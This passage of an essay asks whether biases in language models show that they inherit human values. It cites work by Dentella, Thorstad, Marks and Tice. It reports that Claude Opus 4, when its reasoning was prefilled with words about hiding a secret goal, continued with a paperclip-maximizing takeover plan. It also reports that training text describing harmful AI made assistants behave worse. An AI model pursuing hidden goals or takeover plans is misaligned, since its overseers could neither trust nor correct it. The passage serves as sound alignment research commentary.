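Dentella and colleagues argue against the second assumption with the example of a self-driving car heading toward three pedestrians. If the car turns, it will hit one person instead. A car biased toward inaction will continue and hit the three. Removing the bias would not make the car neutral, because it means deciding that the car should turn, which is a moral position that many people reject.

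They extend this point to biases that only models have, including the yes–no bias. That bias has no obvious benefit, but consistency alone doesn't determine which answer to keep. A developer who removes the bias still has to decide how willing the model should be to recommend a step such as leaving a job.

The argument has less force for errors of logic and probability. If 15% of a city's cabs are blue and a witness who is right 80% of the time says a cab was blue, the probability that it was blue is 41%, and nobody's values depend on getting this wrong. In an article for Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, the philosopher David Thorstad takes a middle position, arguing that some claimed biases in language models turn out to be absent or even desirable when examined properly, while others are real and harmful. He wants to reduce the harmful biases without assuming that every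 departure from a textbook standard is one of them.

Dentella and colleagues suggest that developers could keep a bias only where it works well in practice, but acknowledge that someone has to decide what counts as working well. A hospital may want a model that hesitates before recommending an irreversible operation, and an emergency service may not. This defense of biases isn't evidence that models inherit human values, because the case for keeping or removing a bias depends on its effects, whether it came from human text, from tuning or from the way a model computes.

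### Human values include favoritism and hypocrisy

If pretraining does give models humanlike values, as the optimistic argument claims, these would include kindness and fairness, but also favoring one's own group, blaming people for bad luck and condemning others for what one does oneself. The training text includes writing meant to deceive, insult and recruit for wars, as well as writing meant to comfort and teach. Anyone who cites biases as evidence that models faithfully absorb human traits can't then assume that models absorb only the good ones.

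People also disagree about values, so even a model that perfectly acquired human values from its training text would have one person's values or a mixture of many people's. The mixture would depend on who wrote most of the text, and those writers may not represent everyone the model affects.

A model that inherited human faults along with ordinary human decency might still be safe enough to correct, since most people are somewhat selfish and unfair but few would want to wipe out humanity. However, ordinary decency developed among people who had roughly equal power and had to live with each other, and history gives many examples of people who behaved worse once nobody could stop them. Copies of a widely used model would also share the same faults, whereas different people's faults partly offset each other.

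Marks and colleagues see a different advantage in humanlike faults, which is that people would recognize them. If the Assistant resembles a human character, any dangerous motives should be familiar, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers could use the many examples of these motives in the model's training text to look for them inside the model. This would make a bad character easier to detect, but not less likely to occur.

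They also recommend adding stories of AI systems that behave well to the training text, because so much fiction portrays AI as dangerous. When they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. They think it very unlikely that training rewarded this goal. The model apparently drew on stories about AI to complete the sentence.

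An experiment by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, supports the recommendation. Adding more descriptions of harmful AI behavior to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of good AI behavior made it behave better. The researchers changed the text and observed the result after tuning, so their experiment gives more direct evidence than any bias does that pretraining text can influence how an assistant treats people. But the added text described AI systems, so the assistant may have learned how an AI is expected to behave. A similar experiment with descriptions of people would be needed to show whether models also absorb values from how humans treat each other.
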